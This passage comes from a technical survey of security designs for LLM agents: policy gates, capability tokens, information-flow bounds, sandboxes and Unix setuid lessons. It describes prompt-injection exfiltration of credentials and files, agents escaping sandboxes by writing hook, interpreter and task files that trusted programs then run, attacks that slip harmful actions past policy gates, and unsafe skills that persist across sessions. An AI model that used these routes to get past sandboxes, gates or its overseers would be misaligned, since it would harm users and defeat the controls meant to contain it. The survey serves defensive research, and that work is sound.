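The choice of benchmark probably makes SEAgent appear to block fewer legitimate tasks than it would in practice. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo only to measure security, but many of its ordinary requests require the agent to read a message or file and then act on it. SEAgent's first rule would refuse many of these actions whether or not the content was malicious. On API-Bank, the two wrongly blocked tasks both used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia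 as trusted would prevent this. It would also remove the protection against malicious instructions in Wikipedia articles, which anyone can edit.

SEAgent's labels don't change while the agent runs, and its designers assume all tools come from a trusted developer kit. If an agent wrote a tool, somebody else would need to label that tool, because an agent that could label its own tools could exempt them from the rules.

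### Approving the exact bytes

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses one policy for every task. An operator writes the policy, in this case a file of 17 rules, and stores it where the agent can't change it. The agent proposes actions, and a gate checks each one against the policy and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

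Actions reach the gate either as shell commands or as structured requests. A structured request contains an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and arguments of predefined types, so the gate can check it without interpreting shell text, much as OpenSSH's monitor reads a request type and its data.

Jing tested the system with 54 harmless tasks and 117 workable attempts to get a harmful action past the gate by expressing it in an unusual form.

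| Protection | Harmful actions that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules on command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Complete policy layer | 30.8% | 0% |
| Complete policy layer and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The figures count a referral to a person as an approval, because a hijacked agent might be able to approve its own requests. A version that accepted only structured requests let through 22.2%, but only 18 of the attempts could be expressed that way, so this figure isn't comparable with the others.

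The complete policy layer let through 36 harmful actions, and the sandbox stopped 27 of them because it restricts which files a process can touch, however the command is written. The harmless tasks failed because the two layers had different boundaries. For example, the policy layer allowed the agent to write in the temporary folder, but the sandbox did not.

The result for the sandbox came from a simulation. When Jing ran the relevant attempts against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, which is almost the same rate, but they were not the cases the simulation had predicted. One of them revealed a real flaw, because the sandbox did not stop deletions on a different disk volume.

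Testing also revealed faults in the approval process. At first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so the agent could change the file after approval. Now the gate records a hash of the file, and the executor checks the hash just before running the file. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of attempts to misuse an approval, up from 61.3%. An approval could also work more than once. Jing fixed this by having the executor record each approval's use. OpenSSH's monitor similarly accepts some requests only once.

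Another programming error made the gate refuse some valid structured requests. In the overall results the error looked like extra strictness, so a low attack rate alone would not have revealed it.

### Counting the information that gets through

An allowed request can still carry something harmful in its contents. *L3M* puts a number on how much, using two small arrangements of agents.

The unprivileged bug-report reader may answer only yes, no or unclear. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely options. Each of the reader's answers therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. This limits how much the report's author can influence the main agent through one call.

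The limit applies to each call, so more information can get through over repeated calls. Ten calls allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of answers, which is about 15.8 bits. A single answer can also do harm if the agent takes an important step whenever it receives a yes. The limit restricts how many different things a stranger can make the agent do through this route, but the answer can still be wrong.

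The calculation also assumes that the main agent learns only the word. L3M turns any other reply, failure or timeout into "unclear", so an error message can't carry extra text. But the main agent gets extra information if it can tell a quick "no" from a slow one, or if it can detect a failure separately.

The second arrangement protects against leaks of private data. One agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, while another, the researcher, can search the web but can't read the company's files. The first agent sends the researcher a question such as "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", and the researcher sends back a summary.

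Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends to the researcher, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If M always occupies exactly k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The first term is how much an outsider can learn about the source code from the researcher's traffic, given what is already public. It can't exceed what M reveals about the code, because M is the researcher's only access to the code and processing M can't add information about the code. M can't reveal more than its own information content, H(M | Z), which is at most 8k bits for a message of k bytes.

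If k is 100, for example, the researcher can make any number of web searches and still leak at most 800 bits. Most source code is much larger than that, but three 256-bit encryption keys would fit, so the bound protects bulk data much better than short secrets.

The bound holds only if M includes everything that passes from the private agent to the researcher. Twenty messages of 100 bytes raise the limit to 16,000 bits. The private agent has to pad its messages to a fixed length, because otherwise the length could carry information. M must also include the timing and number of messages, shared files and anything else one agent can observe about the other, unless the owner rules them out. L3M's grants can separate the two agents, but they don't prove that no side route exists, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the information they exchange.

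*L3M* describes such a limit, which its developers have not implemented. The harness would label private data by kind and, for each kind, count the bytes an agent had read and all the bytes it sent afterwards. The agent could leak no more data of that kind than the smaller count. For example, an agent that has read 64 private bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each can leak at most 64 bytes. Every route into and out of the agent would need a meter, and the harness would treat data from an unknown source as private.

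### When a person has to approve

All of these systems sometimes ask a person to decide. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that this works poorly when it happens often. Users approved 93% of prompts, and the number of prompts fell by 84% once a sandbox was in place. Anthropic also reports that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

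A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. The website Hyrax reports a more direct test, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall during the session.

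Anthropic made this classifier the default on several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). It clearly did better than the testers but still missed 116 dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may therefore judge a whole plan more carefully than a long series of commands, though they often reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

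A sandbox requires fewer decisions while the agent works but more setup beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. If an agent makes its own tools, its owner could have to reconfigure the sandbox constantly, unless the new tools need only the access it already allows.

In Anthropic's internal test with the emailed prompt, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Attention to prompts would not necessarily have prevented this. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from the user's intent, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Progent might also have failed, because it writes its first policy from the user's request and assumes that the request is honest.

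Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have worked reliably. When people at the company later shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Every function behind an allowed address

A network filter's interface can be too wide, as Cowork's was. The filter let the agent reach only approved addresses, but these had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

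To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that machine, so uploads to other accounts fail. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch data from somewhere else. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But an agent that became root in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

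Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as a grant of every function the address offers. Here one address gave access to both the model that Cowork needed and file storage for any Anthropic customer. Similarly, an owner who allows a code-hosting site so the agent can download packages may also have allowed it to publish files there. L3M's network tokens also name hosts, and *L3M* warns that permitting a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

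Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox can limit what an agent does at an address it is allowed to reach. According to the company's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026), OpenShell blocks every connection unless a rule names both the destination and the program making the request. For many web services, it can also decrypt the request and check its method and path, so an owner can let the agent read from a service but not write to it, or use only some of its functions. Nvidia gives no measurements of how well this works.

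An agent with read-only access can still leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Nvidia also suggests starting with a strict policy and loosening it after reviewing the refused connections. That saves work, but a hijacked agent may have attempted some of those connections, so the owner has to judge each one before allowing it.

Rules that name the calling program are also less precise for an agent that writes its own tools. A Python script runs inside the interpreter, so a rule that lets the interpreter reach an address gives the same access to every Python script the agent writes.

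## Protecting helpers that have more authority than their caller

OpenSSH's monitor creates the worker and decides what the worker starts with. By contrast, an ordinary user starts a setuid program, which then runs as the file's owner, usually root, in an environment the user has set up.

### What a setuid program takes from its caller

OpenSSH's worker can reach the monitor only through one socket and in one format. A setuid program has several more inputs, and its author may not think of all of them as input:

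- The arguments on the command line.
- Environment variables, which are named text settings that a process passes on to the programs it starts. Some of them determine where a program looks for other programs, or which shared libraries it loads.
- The working directory, where the kernel looks up any file name that doesn't start from the top of the file system.
- Open files. By convention a program writes its error messages to descriptor 2, but the caller decides what descriptor 2 refers to.

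Lennart Poettering, the main developer of the Linux service manager systemd, adds scheduling properties, resource groups and security labels to the list. OSnews quotes his complaint that setuid programs "inherit the execution context intended and controlled by unprivileged code". The kernel cleans up a few of these settings, and the program must handle the rest.

The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes some of the precautions taken by the kernel and the rest of the system, and calls them all "ad-hoc fixes". The loader, which brings in shared libraries, treats certain environment variables differently in a setuid program. The kernel has special rules for debuggers. It also forbids ordinary users to call chroot, because a setuid program that inherited their new root directory would read a password file of their choosing.

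### Dropping root for a while or for good

A setuid program can reduce the danger by giving up root whenever it doesn't need it. Its three user IDs determine how completely it gives up root. Suppose user 1000 starts a program owned by root, whose ID is 0.

| Moment | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program has just started | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| It has dropped root temporarily | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
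| It has restored root | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| It has dropped root permanently | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

A program that copies a user's file into a protected print queue would use the temporary drop. It drops root before opening the file, so the kernel checks whether the user may read it, and then restores root to write to the queue. Ritchie's early mail command lacked this kind of check.

The ping program, which tests whether another machine is reachable, is a good candidate for the permanent drop. It traditionally ran as setuid root because only root could open the type of socket it needed. Ping can open the socket first and then set all three IDs to the user's before it reads anything from the network, because the socket's descriptor keeps working after the change.

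The temporary drop protects against honest mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, but not against an attacker who controls the process.

### What Chen, Wagner and Dean found

*Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) compared the system calls that change these IDs on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. The best known, also called setuid, sets all three IDs on each system when root calls it. When an ordinary user calls it, FreeBSD still sets all three, but Linux and Solaris set only the effective ID. The call reports success either way. So a program that had dropped root temporarily and then called setuid to drop it permanently would do so on FreeBSD, but on Linux and Solaris it would keep root as its saved ID.

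The differences go back to early Unix, which had only the real and effective IDs and gave a process no way to drop root and get it back. System V, AT&T's version, solved this by adding the saved ID. BSD, Berkeley's version, let a process swap its real and effective IDs. The POSIX standard later made the result depend on whether the process had "appropriate privileges", and let each system define that term.

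Chen and colleagues found reading kernel source code slow and error-prone, so they built a model of every possible state of a process's IDs and how each call moved the process between states. Three 32-bit IDs have (2³²)³ = 2⁹⁶ possible combinations, far too many to test. But the kernels only copied IDs or compared them with each other and with zero, so the calls work the same way for every ordinary user. For a program that deals with root and one ordinary user, each ID has two possible values, which leaves 2³ = 8 states. A test program put a real process into each state, tried every call and recorded the result within a few seconds.

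The model exposed errors in the manuals that programmers relied on. For example, Red Hat's page for the call that changes group IDs said that the kernel checks the caller's effective group ID, but it checks the effective user ID. The model also revealed a bug in Linux that could leave root in the fourth ID, which is used for file access, after a process had dropped it from the other three.

Such confusion can leave a program with privileges it tried to drop, as happened in two versions of Sendmail. Version 8.10.1 was setuid root and called setuid to drop root permanently before doing anything risky for a user. A Linux bug let the user remove the permission that the call needed for its full effect, so the call changed only the effective ID and still reported success. The developers then made Sendmail safer by running it with the privileges of a special mail group instead of root. But without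 root, the call that had dropped group privileges completely now dropped them only from the effective group ID. In both versions an attacker also needed another bug to take control of Sendmail, but dropping privileges was supposed to make such a takeover harmless.

Chen and colleagues recommended a newer call, setresuid, which sets each of the three user IDs explicitly. A program should drop its group privileges before its user privileges, because it may need root to drop the group. Afterwards it should check that the call succeeded, read the IDs back, and try to regain root to confirm that it can't.

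### How long flaws in sudo and pkexec lasted

Even a program that handles its IDs correctly can have a flaw in the code that runs while it is root. Sudo, a setuid program on most Unix-like systems, lets users run commands as root or another user if the rules in a file called sudoers allow it. Pkexec does a similar job on Linux as part of polkit, a system that lets unprivileged programs request privileged actions. Researchers reported two serious flaws in these programs in 2021 and two more in 2025.

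| Flaw | In the code since | Reported | Approximate time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudo: handling of arguments | July 2011 | January 2021 | 9½ years |
| Pkexec: handling of arguments | May 2009 | November 2021 | 12½ years |
| Sudo: host option | September 2013 | April 2025 | 11½ years |
| Sudo: chroot option | June 2023 | April 2025 | Just under 2 years |

Qualys' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021) traces the first flaw to two pieces of code that processed special characters in the caller's arguments under slightly different conditions. The mismatch let sudo write beyond the memory it had set aside. According to Sudo's *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping*, any local user could exploit this to become root without a password or an entry in the sudoers file.

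The flaw in pkexec was also a memory error. According to Qualys' *PwnKit* (2022), the program assumed that its argument list was never empty, which Linux did not guarantee. The error could bring back a dangerous environment variable that the loader had already removed. OpenBSD was safe because its kernel refuses to start any program with an empty argument list. Matthias Schmidt pointed out on a public mailing list that a blog post had described the odd behaviour in 2013, though the post's author apparently didn't realise the consequences.

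Sudo's host option was supposed to let users list what they could do on a different machine. *CVE-2025-32462*, by sudo maintainer Todd Miller (2025), reports that the option also took effect when they ran a command. A rule that gave someone root on a test machine could therefore give them root on a production machine, with no memory error involved. This affected sites that distribute one sudoers file to many machines, which *Sudo host option elevation of privilege* (Mirch, 2025) describes as common in large companies. Mirch found the flaw while deliberately looking at options that few people use. Sudo now accepts the host option only for listing.

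The newest flaw came from an attempted improvement to how sudo finds a command when the caller asks for a different root directory. *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025) dates the change to a June 2023 release. Miller's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) explains that sudo switched to the caller's root directory while it was still evaluating the rules, so it read system configuration from a place the caller controlled. The kernel stops ordinary users from calling chroot to prevent this problem, but sudo was making the call for them. OpenSSH's server, by comparison, only accepts a root directory that root owns. Miller reversed the change and plans to remove the option because it is error-prone and few people seem to use it.

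### Hardening on Unix

Most hardening reduces what the caller controls. Sudo can discard the caller's environment variables and use a fixed search path, the list of directories where the system looks for a command. The kernel stores the setuid bit with each file, so administrators can find every setuid program with one search of the disk and look for those that nobody needs. Qualys suggested removing the bit from pkexec as a stopgap for people who couldn't install the patch. OpenBSD replaced sudo with doas, which is still setuid but much smaller.

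Since version 3.5, Linux has also had a flag called no_new_privs that switches off the setuid mechanism for one process and everything it starts. Any process can set the flag, and no process can clear it. A setuid program started under the flag runs with only its caller's privileges. If all of a user's processes have the flag, an attacker running as that user can't become root by attacking sudo or pkexec directly.

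The flag only affects what happens when a process starts a new program. A process that is already root can still change its user ID, and any process can still receive an open descriptor from another one. The kernel documentation warns that the flag may prevent some security modules from tightening their restrictions on a new program. An unprivileged process also needs the flag to install a filter on its own system calls, and the filter stays in force for every program that the process starts.

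OpenBSD has two calls, pledge and unveil, that a program's author can add to restrict the program. With pledge, the program lists the groups of system calls it will still need, such as those for reading files or using the network. It can shorten the list later but not extend it, and by default the kernel kills the process if it makes any other call. With unveil, the program lists the paths it will still need and what it may do with each, and it can no longer see the rest of the file system. Programs usually make these calls after startup. The calls suit programs whose authors know in advance what the program will do.

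Other developers have rewritten the privileged program in a safer language. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Memory-safe sudo to become the default in Ubuntu* (2025) introduces sudo-rs, a version of sudo written in Rust. Canonical's *What's new in security for Ubuntu 26.04 LTS?* confirms that sudo-rs is the default in that release, with the original available as a fallback. Johnsson's *Unseed and demote sudo as sudo-rs is the default provider* (May 2026) proposes moving the original out of Ubuntu's main set of packages. Rust should prevent memory errors like the two from 2021, but it would not by itself prevent errors like the two from 2025, in which sudo applied the wrong rule or trusted the wrong directory.

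Poettering's alternative, run0, uses no setuid program. The user runs an unprivileged program, which sends a request to the service manager. Polkit checks that the user may make the request, and the service manager then starts the command in a fresh process. According to the manual page for systemd's *run0*, the command inherits no security credentials or execution context from the caller, and run0 works even where the administrator has disabled setuid programs system-wide.

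The manual lists a few things that still pass from the caller to the command: the terminal type, the working directory if the command runs as root, and in some cases the caller's open files. But run0 passes only selected items, whereas a setuid program receives everything and has to discard what is dangerous. The design still depends on the correctness of the service manager and of polkit, the project that produced pkexec.

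### Trusted programs that act on an agent's files

An agent in a sandbox usually has no setuid program to attack. Bubblewrap, the tool behind Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, sets no_new_privs, so a sandboxed command can't become root through sudo. But the agent shares its project folder with programs outside the sandbox, which have the user's full privileges. If one of these programs reads a file that the agent wrote and acts on it, the agent can get something done that it isn't allowed to do itself.

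*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July by researchers at the security company Pillar, describes seven faults of this general kind in the code editors Cursor and Antigravity and the command-line agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

| Product | Boundary that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension, outside the sandbox, ran an interpreter that the agent had modified in the project | Fixed |
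| Cursor | Rules that protected Git's settings by path missed settings stored elsewhere, and the Git extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a hook file in the project, outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google lowered the severity rating |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker's privileged daemon | Fixed |
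| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name, whatever its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything that its profile did not forbid | Google lowered the severity rating |

In the first four cases the sandbox worked as intended, and the agent wrote only to files the sandbox let it reach. The failure came when another program treated those files as instructions from the user. Project folders contain many such files, because developers use them to tell their tools how to build, test and start a program. The hook file was in `.claude`, a folder used by a competitor's product, so a list of dangerous file names also has to include those used by other companies' tools.

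Replacing a setuid program with a service, as designs like run0 do, improves security only if the service checks who is asking and for what. For example, Docker's daemon starts containers on request and can have extensive access to the host. It doesn't inherit its caller's execution environment, as a setuid program does, but that doesn't protect the host if an agent is allowed to use the daemon's socket and the daemon accepts nearly any request.

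Cohen and colleagues don't say how often an injected prompt would get a model to write such a file, and Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs. There is little doubt that the faults are real, since the vendors accepted the reports and fixed most of the faults. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded its two Antigravity findings and did not pursue them further. Google reasoned that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. That seems a weak reason for a coding tool, because developers routinely open strangers' repositories.

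Similar flaws had appeared a year earlier. Canyon Road, which promotes a rival containment tool, lists one from August 2025 in which a hostile reply from a tool server could lead to changes in Cursor's settings file, which Cursor then acted on automatically. In another flaw from that month, Cursor kept trusting a tool server's settings after someone had changed them, because the user had approved an earlier version.

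Cohen and colleagues recommend two repairs that would affect a self-tooling agent differently. One is to require approval whenever the agent creates or changes a file that another program might run. An agent that makes its own tools does this constantly, so the user would see many prompts. The other is to run the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. A Python extension inside the sandbox could still run a modified interpreter, but the interpreter would have no more access than the agent already had. This is the same idea as no_new_privs, and it doesn't require anybody to recognise the dangerous file.

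### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

Coding agents commonly ask users whether they trust a folder before starting work in it. The question comes too late if the agent has already acted on the folder's settings. The CVE catalogue lists two such flaws in Claude Code, both of which Anthropic has fixed. In versions before 1.0.111 (CVE-2025-59536), code from a project could run before the user had answered. In versions before 2.0.65 (CVE-2026-21852), Claude Code could apply a project's settings and send requests under them before asking, which could expose the user's access key.

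Sudo's chroot flaw involved the same timing mistake. Sudo used configuration from the caller's directory while it was still deciding what the caller was allowed to do. As before, the remedy is to finish that decision using only trusted data and read the rest afterwards. This is hard to maintain because a program reads settings early to know how to start, and each new setting might be read too soon.

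Asking the user at the right moment still doesn't cover files that appear later. A user who trusts a folder on Monday has not seen the hook that the agent writes there on Tuesday. When an agent builds its own tools, a user who decides only once whether to trust the whole folder therefore knows little about what it will contain after a week's work.

### Replaced tools and links that lead elsewhere

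When a program starts another by a short name such as "git", the system looks through the directories in the search path and runs the first match. Anyone who controls the search path, or can write to one of its directories, can decide which program runs. This is why sudo can replace the caller's path with a fixed one.

A harness has the same weakness if it calls its own helpers by short names and the agent can write to a directory on the search path. A sandbox that lets the agent write only to the project folder protects the system's directories, but Python projects often keep their own interpreter in the project folder, and other languages have similar arrangements. Cursor's Python extension looked for interpreters in the project and ran what it found, so the interpreter could be replaced without any change to the search path.

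An agent that installs tools needs a directory for them, and it is convenient to add that directory to the search path. This is compatible with the Unix rule if the agent's shell and the harness have separate search paths. The harness can then call its own helpers by their full pathnames, from directories that the agent can't write to, while the agent's shell finds the new tools as usual.

Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files or directories, cause a related problem because a name inside the project can lead to something outside it. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, start from the well-known fact that a setuid program can't safely check whether its caller may open a file and then open the file itself, because somebody may change what the name refers to between the two steps. A program that temporarily drops root before opening the file avoids this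 gap, because the kernel checks and opens the same file in one operation.

In July 2025 this problem was found in Anthropic's tool server for files, which gives an agent access to a chosen set of directories. Canyon Road's list describes the flaw (CVE-2025-53109) as a link inside an allowed directory that gave access to files outside it. The server accepted the link's name because it appeared to be inside the allowed directory, and a later version fixed this. Here too, newer versions of Linux can check and open a file in one step, with a call that refuses to open anything outside a given directory. A sandbox that hides the rest of the file system also works, because the link's target doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

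### How well the Unix rules fit agents

Most of the Unix rules concern processes and files, and agents consist of processes and files like any other program.

| Unix rule | Use with an agent |
|---|---|
| Clear the environment | Transfers unchanged, and also keeps passwords in environment variables away from tools |
| Use a fixed search path | Transfers unchanged for the harness's own helpers |
| Set no_new_privs | Transfers unchanged for everything the agent starts, but does not affect programs that the user or the editor starts |
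| Check and open a file in one step | Transfers unchanged |
| Decide before reading the caller's settings | Transfers, but must also cover settings that the agent writes later |
| Let the program restrict itself, as with pledge and unveil | Works for the harness and its fixed helpers; for a tool that the agent writes, the harness has to impose the limits from outside |
| Rewrite the program in a memory-safe language | Prevents memory errors in the harness, but none of Pillar's seven findings was described as one |
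| Replace the setuid program with a service | Transfers if the service checks each request |
| Reduce the number of setuid files | No direct equivalent |
| Verify that privileges are gone | Works for the process, but not for text that the model has read |

Administrators can follow the rule about reducing setuid files because they can find every such file by its setuid bit. The rule has no equivalent for editor extensions, build tools and background services that might run something from a project folder, because nothing marks them. The set of such programs also changes whenever the user installs another extension.

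These programs also receive no signal to take precautions. When a setuid program starts, its real and effective IDs usually differ, and the loader uses that difference to determine when to ignore dangerous environment variables. A Python extension runs under the user's ID and reads files that belong to the user, including those the agent has written. The kernel cannot distinguish this from a person working on their own project.

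Chen and colleagues' advice to confirm that a privilege drop has worked is just as hard to apply to the model. A process can check by reading back its three user IDs and trying to become root again. The harness has no similar test for whether a hostile web page still influences a model that has read it. It can discard the whole context, but then the agent also loses what it learned from the page.

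Cohen and colleagues want tools to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. Unix already records an owner for every file, and OpenSSH relies on this when it refuses a root directory that doesn't belong to root. If an agent had its own account, the files it created would carry that account's ID, and a trusted program could refuse to act on them. But if the agent were allowed to edit a file the user owned, the owner would stay the same, and the agent's new lines would look like the user's.

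## Admitting tools that the agent has written

No daemon is a close precedent for an agent that writes its own tools. In such an agent, the model that reads strangers' text also writes code, and the harness then offers that code back to the model as a tool. OpenSSH's monitor, by contrast, never has to decide whether to accept new code from its worker.

Operating systems research offers a closer precedent, because some designers wanted users to be able to extend a trusted system with untrusted code. *L3M* lists four approaches. SPIN (1995) relied on a type-safe programming language. VINO (1996) wrapped each extension in a transaction and undid the transaction if the extension failed. With proof-carrying code (1997), the extension's author supplies a proof of safety that a small checker can verify. Singularity (2007) avoided the problem by sealing each process against new code once it had started.

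### Tools that outlive the session

If an agent saves nothing between sessions, hostile text that hijacks it loses its influence when the session ends. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a single bad tool can persist in a self-evolving agent and affect every task that reuses it. By then, the text that led the agent to write the tool may be gone, in which case a filter that checks later sessions for prompt injection won't detect it.

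*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) sets out two conditions for one session to influence another. The first session has to leave something behind, such as a memory, a file or a database entry, and the later session has to load it. The item may load automatically, or only when the agent searches for it, opens the file or calls a tool. A saved tool meets the first condition by design and the second as soon as the agent calls it in a later session.

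A different agent, with wider permissions than the agent that wrote the tool, may also use it later. Suppose an agent that can read only public web pages writes a tool for formatting reports, and an agent with access to customer records starts using it. A fault in the tool can then expose records that its author could not open. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the tool's author in the role of the compiler's user.

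### How often self-made tools cause harm

A tool that an agent has written can do harm even if nobody is attacking the agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair gave the agent a harmless reason to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. The second needed the same kind of tool in a riskier situation, such as an archive containing file names that lead outside the chosen folder. A model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

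On average across eight models, 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. In the detailed results, only GPT-4o, the worst of the eight, reached 76%, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76% and the survey repeats it. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because each of the 25 cases targeted a known type of vulnerability. All eight models are also now old.

The tool was faulty in 34.5% of runs. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check between two steps. Even a perfect inspection of new tools would therefore have prevented only about half of the unsafe runs.

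*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent carries out a harmful request and saves the procedure as a skill. In its example, a user tells a coding agent to add a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard practice. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the skill and sends the files out again. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

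The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence mixed nine harmful requests with nine related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the saved skills, so any change in later behaviour had to come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agent (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes or OpenClaw) and method of writing skills, all with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

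All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, 13.1% of the tasks in the new session led to harm. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%. In two combinations that they examined more closely, three harmful requests raised the rate to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

These figures depend on the model, which carried out around half of the harmful requests even without saved skills. A model that refused more of them would have fewer harmful procedures to save. But an owner might not notice the problem from the agent's performance, because in 12 of the 15 combinations that did harm, the agent also completed more tasks in the new session than without skills.

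Skills can also affect how an agent judges new requests. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that personal agents became more vulnerable to prompt injection after learning from their users' feedback. One of the two systems tested turns finished sessions into skills and adds them to the prompt in later conversations. The agent may then treat its owner's earlier permission as covering a task that a stranger has put in a new document.

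### No more authority than the author had

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for a privileged admission step before the agent uses a new tool, to decide what the tool may reach, which checks apply to it and what to log. Somebody has to make these decisions for every tool. L3M and another system, Agent libOS, avoid most of them by never giving a new tool more authority than the agent already had. The agent can add any number of operations, but none can reach a file or network address that the agent couldn't reach before.

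Researchers at Amazon wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each agent in L3M has a grant that lists what it may do, such as which Git branches it may change, which hosts it may contact and whether it may start other agents. A person writes the first grant. When an agent starts a child agent, the harness refuses any requested grant that goes beyond the parent's.

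The grant is in a part of a shared Git repository that the agent can't write to, and the file tools reject any path that leads to the agent's local copy. An agent whose grant includes a shell without a sandbox is an exception, because it could change its own grant with one command, and only the review of that command could prevent this.

When an agent starts, the harness reads the grant and creates one capability token for each authority in it. The file token lists the directories the agent may use, and the network token lists the hosts. Every function that touches the outside world requires the matching token as an argument, so code without a network token can't express a request for a web page. The harness offers the model only the tools that the agent's tokens cover. L3M checks each operation against the token again just before the operating system carries it out.

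This is close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler at Tymshare. Only the module that defines a type of token can create tokens of that type. Whenever developers build L3M, a program checks for code that breaks this rule or calls the operating system directly, and the build fails if it finds any.

### From a file to a usable tool

*L3M* uses the example of an agent that has to collect the TODO comments in a project, the notes in which programmers mark unfinished work. The agent could open the files one by one, but each file would take up space in its context and require more calls to the model. It can instead write a short Lean program that does the whole scan, and save it as `todos.lean` in its folder of programs. Saving this file is an ordinary edit, which needs no review. The next time the agent starts, the harness loads the file and makes three checks:

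1. **The seal.** The file must contain a single expression in a restricted form of Lean. The harness checks this before Lean processes the expression, because processing it can already run code. Everything the program depends on must also be safe, which rules out native code, forged tokens and unproved assumptions.
2. **The type.** The program has to declare its footprint, a list of the kinds of access it uses. Lean's type checker gives it the functions for those kinds and no others. The TODO counter lists only reading files. If it also tried to fetch a web page, it would fail the check.
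3. **The surface.** The footprint can include only the eleven kinds of access that L3M allows for such programs. These include reading and writing files, local Git operations and the network, but not running a shell or building software. The harness then offers the program to the model only if the agent's tokens cover the footprint.

The TODO counter passes, and the model gets a tool called `Program_todos`. When the model calls it, the program receives the agent's file token, reads the files without calling the model again, and returns a summary. It runs without review because it only reads. L3M would review a program that signs requests to Amazon's cloud service, because L3M can't undo such access and no token limits it.

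To learn what the program can do, a person needs to read only its footprint, not its code. The footprint serves as the kind of permission list that a phone app has and an agent usually lacks. The list is short but coarse, since "reads files" covers every directory in the agent's file token, though the counter needs only one folder of source code.

*LACUNA* (2026) also has a compiler check the agent's code before it runs. It argues that a sandbox may stop a script halfway and leave files in an inconsistent state, whereas a program that fails the compiler's check has changed nothing. But no compiler can determine which host a program will contact if the program computes the address while running, so L3M still needs its tokens at run time.

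### Separating writing from running

An agent may run a sealed program that it wrote, because the checks limit what the program can do. L3M can't limit an ordinary compiled program or a build script this way, so it doesn't let the agent that wrote one also run it.

W^X, a rule that OpenBSD helped to popularise, lets a page of memory be writable or executable but not both at once, so bytes that an attacker writes into memory can't run as code. *L3M* applies the same idea to agents. One party writes the code but can't run it, a gate approves the exact bytes by recording their hash, and another party runs those bytes but can't change them.

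The Makefile described earlier is the simplest case. An agent writes it, and a person approves it. A larger build uses two agents, a builder and a runner.

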